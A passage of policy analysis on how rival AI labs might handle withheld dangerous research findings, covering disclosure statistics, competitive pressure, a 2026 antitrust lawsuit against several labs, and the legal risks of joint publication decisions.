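Labs can't easily compare rulings they won't describe. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI withheld the dates that outsiders would need to tell which of them found a weakness first or how long each took to report it. Outsiders also can't calculate how often two labs agree without knowing what they blocked. Each lab could at least publish how many findings it withheld in a year, in which fields, and how many it later released.

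Competition discourages a lab from being stricter than its rivals. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic's policy lists some protections it will maintain whatever its competitors do, including filters and access controls on models that cross its chemical and biological thresholds. Such promises matter most when rivals are lax, but they help less with publication, because a lab that keeps a finding secret can't stop another lab from releasing the same one.

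A pact between rival labs not to publish or sell something could look like a violation of US antitrust law, which forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders publicly supported slower AI development and that this amounted to an illegal agreement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

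A lawsuit does not prove that such an agreement exists, but it can make company lawyers wary of any meeting between labs. A government request may not remove the antitrust risk. In 1940 the US Supreme Court held that oil companies could not excuse price-fixing by showing that officials had known about it and tacitly approved. Pausing research at the NSA's request is different from fixing prices, but a written order with a clear legal basis would protect companies better than a private request.

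A vote among labs on whether one of them may publish a paper probably carries the most legal risk, because competitors would be deciding what a company can release. A common hazard scale is probably less risky, because each lab still chooses its own threshold, and shared test cases less risky again, because an independent body can collect the rulings and publish the scores without the labs discussing what to withhold. A lab can also raise its own bar for publishing, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest, without consulting the others, but it would have more reason to do so if published scores showed that the others had raised theirs.
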